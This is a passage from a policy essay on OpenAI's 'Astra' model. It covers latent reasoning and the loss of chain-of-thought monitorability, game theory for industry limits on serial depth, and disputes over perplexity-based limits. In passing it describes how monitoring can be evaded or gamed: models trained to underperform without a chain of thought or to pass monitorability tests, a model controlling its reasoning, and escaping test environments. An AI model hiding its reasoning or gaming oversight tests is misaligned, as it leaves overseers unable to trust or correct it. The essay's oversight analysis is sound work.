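Researchers who stay silent can also lose credibility once the technique appears. Those who had written about latent reasoning in 2025 could point to a dated record when the news came out. Constantin built an article around Pachocki having co-written a paper asking developers to report how monitorable their models were. Without that paper, journalists could not have held OpenAI to a public standard that he had helped write. Alexander, who had faced accusations over *AI 2027*, could now joke that a company had built what the scenario warned about.

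OpenAI is the clearest example of how silence can damage trust. The public learned about Astra's architecture from an anonymous source, and *Astra is hard to monitor* describes trust in the company as lower than ever in the reactions that followed. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, wrote that after the Hugging Face incident he would no longer give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. If the company had published the depth figure with an explanation of looping, it would probably still have faced criticism, but much less suspicion.

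Researchers who criticise their own employer's product may risk more than embarrassment, because they depend on that employer. Tomek Korbak nevertheless wrote, as an OpenAI employee, that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability. An outsider who is wrong about Astra mostly loses some standing, so for outsiders a carefully worded warning usually seems better than silence, provided they correct any errors as fast as Larsen did.

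### What the warnings changed

The most direct effect was on what OpenAI said. Pachocki's complaint about "confused reporting" shows that the coverage prompted his statement, which gave a depth figure and, Kahn reports, promised more details later. Olson adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured the public the day after the leak that the company was "sprinting on safety priorities". But the leak alone, without the alarm that followed, might have been enough to prompt a statement.

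Five days after the leak, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for widely mandated safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Carroll said it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared limits for monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further degradation beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is. All three statements resemble what critics had been asking for, but OpenAI's own findings about Astra would have given its staff reason to speak up even without the critics.

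Press coverage changed more visibly. Within about four days, Fortune, Axios, Semafor and Bloomberg Opinion had explained to general readers why a model's written reasoning matters. Two used the word "neuralese", which they very likely took from the safety researchers' posts. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also commented publicly on Astra's monitorability, but he was responding to UK AI Security Institute tests that must have begun before the leak.

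Other developments are harder still to credit to warnings:

- OpenAI says that it limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. It might also have stopped at a few loops because more would have been a poor use of computation.
- Astra's system card reports monitorability in detail, as the 2025 position paper had asked. But several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which might have run such tests without any public appeal.
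- OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning model, o1-preview, partly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. It released that model in 2024, before Coconut appeared.
- Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations. Constantin connects this duty with the position paper's request, but that doesn't mean the paper led to it.

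### Evidence of an attention hazard

The events of September 2026 are a poor test of whether warnings spread interest in latent reasoning, because rival companies learned at the same time that safety researchers feared looping and that OpenAI had found it worth using. The news about OpenAI could have changed their plans on its own. *AI 2027* and the position paper are better tests because neither reported that a company had adopted the technique.

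Companies' internal records would be the best evidence of whether public warnings lead them to try latent reasoning. A project proposal that cited *AI 2027* as a reason to try it would be strong evidence that they do. A proposal that cited only technical papers, or that was written before the scenario was published, would be evidence against this. Engineers' memories would be much less reliable, since anyone who worked on the subject in 2025 had probably heard about it from several sources.

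Counts of new projects could help if researchers compared them with similar work that nobody had warned about. Suppose that companies started four latent-reasoning projects in the six months before April 2025 and ten in the six months after, while projects on other ways to make reasoning cheaper rose from five to eight. If latent reasoning would otherwise have grown at the same rate, there would have been

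4 × (8 / 5) = 6.4

new projects, which leaves about 3.6 to explain. The warning could account for some of them, but so could the recurrent-depth paper of February 2025, so the researchers would also need to know what each team had been reading.

Different evidence would support Carroll's fear. If he is right, managers at other companies will have approved more loops, or given up readable reasoning, on the grounds that OpenAI already had. The evidence would be stronger if they did so after Pachocki's correction while still believing the rumour. If they cited their own experiments instead, the false belief probably mattered little.

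Researchers could test the related danger that models learn about CoT monitoring from public discussion in their training data. A team could train two models on the same data, except with documents about monitoring removed for one of them, and compare how well each hides misbehaviour from a monitor. If the model trained on those documents hid more, public warnings would do harm regardless of what builders already know. Companies could reduce that harm by filtering their training data, while public discussion continued.

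## Agreements between safety and capabilities researchers

Micah Carroll feared that companies would give up readable reasoning because they believed OpenAI already had. One researcher avoiding latent-reasoning work can't prevent that. The companies might prevent it by all agreeing to a limit, such as a cap on how much a model computes between readable tokens, but each would need reason to think the others were complying. How hard it is to give them that assurance depends largely on how much a company gains by breaking the limit.

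### Two laboratories and four quantities

Imagine two rival laboratories whose models reason in text. Each can keep its models' reasoning readable or switch to a latent method. Four quantities determine what each should do:

- a is what a laboratory gains if it alone switches, because its models become cheaper or better than its rival's.
- b is what it loses if only the rival switches.
- p is what it loses when its own models become harder to oversee, for instance through accidents, lawsuits and faults that take longer to find.
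- q is what it loses when the rival's models become harder to oversee, since one company's accident can bring distrust or strict rules on all of them.

If both switch, neither gains an advantage over the other. Setting the payoff at zero when both keep readable reasoning, each laboratory gets:

| | Rival keeps readable reasoning | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory keeps readable reasoning | 0 | −b − q |
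| Laboratory switches | a − p | −p − q |

If its rival holds back, a laboratory does best to hold back too when the loss from switching to latent reasoning (p) is larger than the gain from taking the lead (a). If the rival has switched, the laboratory should hold back only when p is larger than the harm from falling behind (b). The harm b is probably larger than the gain a from an equal lead, because a company that falls behind can lose investors and staff as well as customers.

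Suppose that for each 10% saving in computation, a laboratory that switches alone gains 2 points and its rival loses 4, and that p is 5 and q is 3. These numbers are invented.

| Saving | Switch alone | Hold back alone | Both switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | −7 | −8 | Each holds back whatever the other does |
| 20% | −1 | −11 | −8 | Each holds back only if the other does (an assurance game) |
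| 40% | +3 | −19 | −8 | Each gains by switching whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma) |

With these numbers, the game becomes an assurance game at a saving of 12.5% and a prisoner's dilemma at 25%. SMELT estimates that looping saves 7 to 18% of training computation, which would be below the threshold for a prisoner's dilemma, while a tenfold saving would be far above it. But p also depends on the method. A company loses little oversight by running each layer twice, so even a small saving may tempt it. The saving would have to be larger for it to replace written reasoning altogether, because it would lose much more oversight.

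In the assurance game, a laboratory should hold back if it puts the probability that its rival will do the same at

(b − p) / (b − a)

or higher. That is one-third when the saving is 15%, three-quarters at 20% and 96% at 24%. As latent methods improve, companies therefore need stronger evidence of one another's restraint, even before any of them would gain by cheating.

If laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma only once, no amount of trust is enough to sustain an agreement. If they deal with each other for years, each can respond to a breach by switching to latent reasoning too. In the 40% row, a laboratory that switches secretly gains 3 points a quarter until its rival finds out, after which both lose 8 points a quarter. Over ten quarters, the cheater comes out ahead only if the switch stays secret for at least eight. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter a company that expected a short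 lead to be decisive.

Governments and courts can change the game by raising p. According to Asianet Newsable, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly developing models without necessary safeguards, citing the attack on Hugging Face. If the threat of such suits raised p from 5 to 9, the prisoner's dilemma in the 40% row would become an assurance game.

### Checking a limit when the architecture is secret

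A company's customers see a model's words but not its layers, so the company could increase the number of times the model loops through its layers without telling anyone. Publishing the whole design would reveal this, but it could also help others build models whose reasoning is harder to read. An agreement would work better if it relied on measurements that reveal little about the design.

| Disclosure | What it could detect | What it gives away | How a company might get around it |
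|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | Extra loops, or vectors in place of written steps | One number, about the same for 100 layers run twice as for 200 run once | Leaving out vectors that pass through shared caches |
| No-CoT capability | Hidden reasoning from any source | Little about the design | Training the model to do badly when it can't write |
| Monitorability score | A fall in how much monitors catch | Little about the design | Choosing easy tests, or training the model to pass them |

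Only someone with access to the model's design can confirm the first figure. Outsiders can measure the second if the company lets them turn off the chain of thought. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable completed 20% of such tasks, Astra would complete about 68%. This kind of result is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether looping or better pretraining produced the difference.

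Outside reviewers could also inspect a company's secrets and publish only their conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a recent precedent. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interview its researchers and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

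An inspection of serial depth would need less disclosure, because the reviewers could publish a single figure, or just whether the model was under the limit. Rivals would still have to trust the reviewers, but not the company's own claims.

### Norms that give way under competition

The Frontier Model Forum recommends four norms for the industry: developers should create and publish tests of monitorability, avoid training chains of thought to look nice, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The second and third apply only "all else equal". The Forum also says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, training that rewards good reasoning steps directly might be worth some loss of monitorability.

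The Forum illustrates the fourth norm with a company that rejects a change that would make its model slightly more capable but much less legible. In the game, a is small and p is large, so a sensible company might reject the change even without the norm. The norms offer much less guidance on changes that bring a large gain. They also include no numerical limit and no provision for anyone to check whether companies comply. They may still be useful in an assurance game, where companies mainly need to know what the others intend to do.

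### Three researchers who wanted a firmer commitment

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability, were working at OpenAI in 2026. With their colleague Jasmine Wang, they pushed for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a letter the three wrote later, in which they say Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

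OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. They describe different reasons:

- Korbak says the company told him, with nothing in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
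- Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes.

Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings about monitorability. On 8 October, the three published their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. In it, they asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve monitorability and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also denied leaking information about Astra's architecture. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

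OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, but it didn't say what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

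The two sides said nearly the same thing about monitorability. OpenAI agreed that preserving it "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Mowshowitz welcomed this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on his blog thezvi, but pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company could reassure its staff only by making a sacrifice or giving some other credible sign of its commitment.

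The letter's proposal was stricter than the Forum's norms, since companies relying on monitorability were not to go ahead with developments that reduce it further. Better pretraining also reduces monitorability, so a strict reading of the letter could rule out much ordinary progress as well as new architectures. That would make p − a negative for many more decisions, and companies would find the rule much harder to accept than a limit on latent methods alone.

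The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, may make an agreement harder to reach, because someone inside each company has to tell outsiders enough about its models to set a limit and check that the company keeps to it. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, a cautious employee will share less than the company would allow.

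### A limit based on perplexity

In September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry had shared safety standards. On 22 November, he made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to CoT monitors. They would set later limits in the same way.

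The proposal is relevant to latent reasoning because models that predict text better can usually solve harder problems without writing out their steps. It would also have companies stop before they lose a safeguard they can't yet replace. But it doesn't specify the first limit or a date for it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that it also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

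Companies would also have to measure perplexity in the same way. The usual figure is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that they might use bits per byte:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long. One company splits it into 250 tokens and reports a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 300 tokens and reports 0.667. Both results come to about 0.29 bits per byte, although the second model's lower log-perplexity makes it seem much better. The companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

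Microsoft could skip this step because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, and thezvi quotes Suleyman as saying this is close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the access to OpenAI's test data a special case.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve (loss is another name for log-perplexity) and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

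His first point is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's loss values with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
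| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Second, Kaplan argues that companies could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

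The first objection rules out a limit on loss alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, because he also wanted other measurements and had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. OpenAI's own November study gives the third objection some support. It found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, so a limit meant to slow the growth of silent reasoning could make the written reasoning less trustworthy.

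A limit on pretraining loss also wouldn't prevent latent reasoning. A company could train a model down to the permitted loss and then teach it to reason in vectors instead of text, as Hao and colleagues did with a pretrained GPT-2. The model's pretraining loss would stay the same. An agreement meant to preserve readable reasoning therefore needs a separate limit on serial depth.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* finds that the gap in loss between frontier models and models trained on a small fixed budget shrinks over time, while the frontier's lead on some other measures keeps growing. If an agreement set a loss limit, many smaller developers might therefore approach it while their models were still much less capable than the leaders'. The agreement would have to include these developers, exempt them or use a different measure.

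Kaplan would track capability after training, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors inside companies and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. He accepts that stronger pretrained models can reason more without showing it, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier models. But he thinks that strengthening monitors as models grow can still help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a test environment. Direct tests of evasion are a better basis than loss for an agreement on readable reasoning, because they would cover any latent method.

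### What companies have promised, and what a law could add

OpenAI has promised to report monitorability and limit its decline, but has not said what the limit is. Microsoft has committed to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set. Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after Pachocki's proposal, though thezvi had worried that securities rules after its IPO might keep it quiet until mid-December. Kaplan described the publication as responding in kind.

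That is how companies would act in an assurance game, where one company's openness makes it easier for the next to follow. But a company gives up much less by publishing a loss curve than by forgoing a cheaper architecture. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that some Google DeepMind researchers have cautioned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. An agreement would also have to include ByteDance, which has trained its own looped models, or the agreement's members would face a rival free to use any method.

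A law could bind American companies that would not agree voluntarily. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to some congressional offices that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company was still working out whether its newer ideas on slowing development could become law. Mowshowitz objected strongly to the draft, partly because it would override some state laws. The bill's effect on latent reasoning would depend largely on whether an evaluator could treat unreadable reasoning as a missing safeguard.

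AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow frontier development. Its simplest option is a temporary, mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A pause would hold back latent-reasoning methods along with all other improvements to these models, so it would avoid disputes over which architectures count as neuralese. It would also cost companies far more than a limit on serial depth, and they would probably resist it much harder.

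### Influence through shared work or refusal

Safety researchers can try to influence colleagues who build more capable models by working with them or by refusing to work with them. The clearest result of working together is the November study of what makes reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki was one of its senior advisers, and Korbak co-authored it through work he did before his dismissal. Twelve days after it appeared, Pachocki proposed limits based on one of the quantities it examined. He had already called for enforceable safety bars in September, so the study may not have changed his mind, but it gave him evidence for a specific measure.

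Shared work also depends on the company's permission. Korbak had helped METR investigate his employer's worst incident and could speak with authority about Astra's reasoning, but he lost his access in a single meeting. Researchers who publish methods and tests that others can use keep some influence after they leave. For instance, people who no longer work at OpenAI can still use the monitorability tests it has released.

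Researchers have less often tried refusing to work on an architecture. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of employees at frontier companies, but signing a petition is much easier than refusing work. Three safety researchers who refused to help with looping would hardly slow it, because they weren't building it. If the few engineers who know how to train a deeply looped model refused, they could delay a company by months while it found or trained replacements.

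Safety researchers are therefore more likely to bring about an agreement if they can persuade some of those engineers. Working with them on technical projects gives safety researchers a chance to do that, and they could make their position clearer by setting an explicit condition. They might help with training and monitoring but tell managers in advance that they will stop if the company raises serial depth past a stated figure. The engineers could adopt the same condition. A group's promise to stop is more credible than an individual's because a company can replace one person more easily than a team.

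### Terms that could hold

An effective agreement would need to limit serial depth, counting vectors passed through shared caches and between agents. Models would also have to meet a minimum monitorability score after training, to catch losses from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Both requirements should cover models that a company uses only internally, because these may do much of the work of building their successors. Small research models could be exempt, so that researchers can keep developing monitors for latent reasoning.

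Independent reviewers would need access to the code and finished models, and the right to publish whether each model had passed. Employees would need written rules on what they may tell the reviewers, and protection from dismissal for following them. The companies should also agree in advance on the conditions for lifting the limit. One reasonable condition is that a monitor for latent reasoning has matched a text monitor in a fair test.

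A notice period would make joining less risky. If a laboratory had to announce months ahead that it planned to exceed the limit, its rivals could prepare and would lose less by having held back. Suppose this reduced b from 8 to 6 in the 20% row of the game. To hold back, each laboratory would then need to think its rival 50% likely to do the same, down from 75%.

Notice alone wouldn't stop a laboratory from adopting a method that saved 40%. The laboratory would gain 3 points by switching alone, so the expected penalty would have to be more than 3 points. If reviewers had a 30% chance of catching a breach, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points, twice what the laboratory loses by weakening its own oversight. Laboratories are unlikely to impose such a large penalty on one another, so a government would probably have to enforce the agreement when the savings are large.
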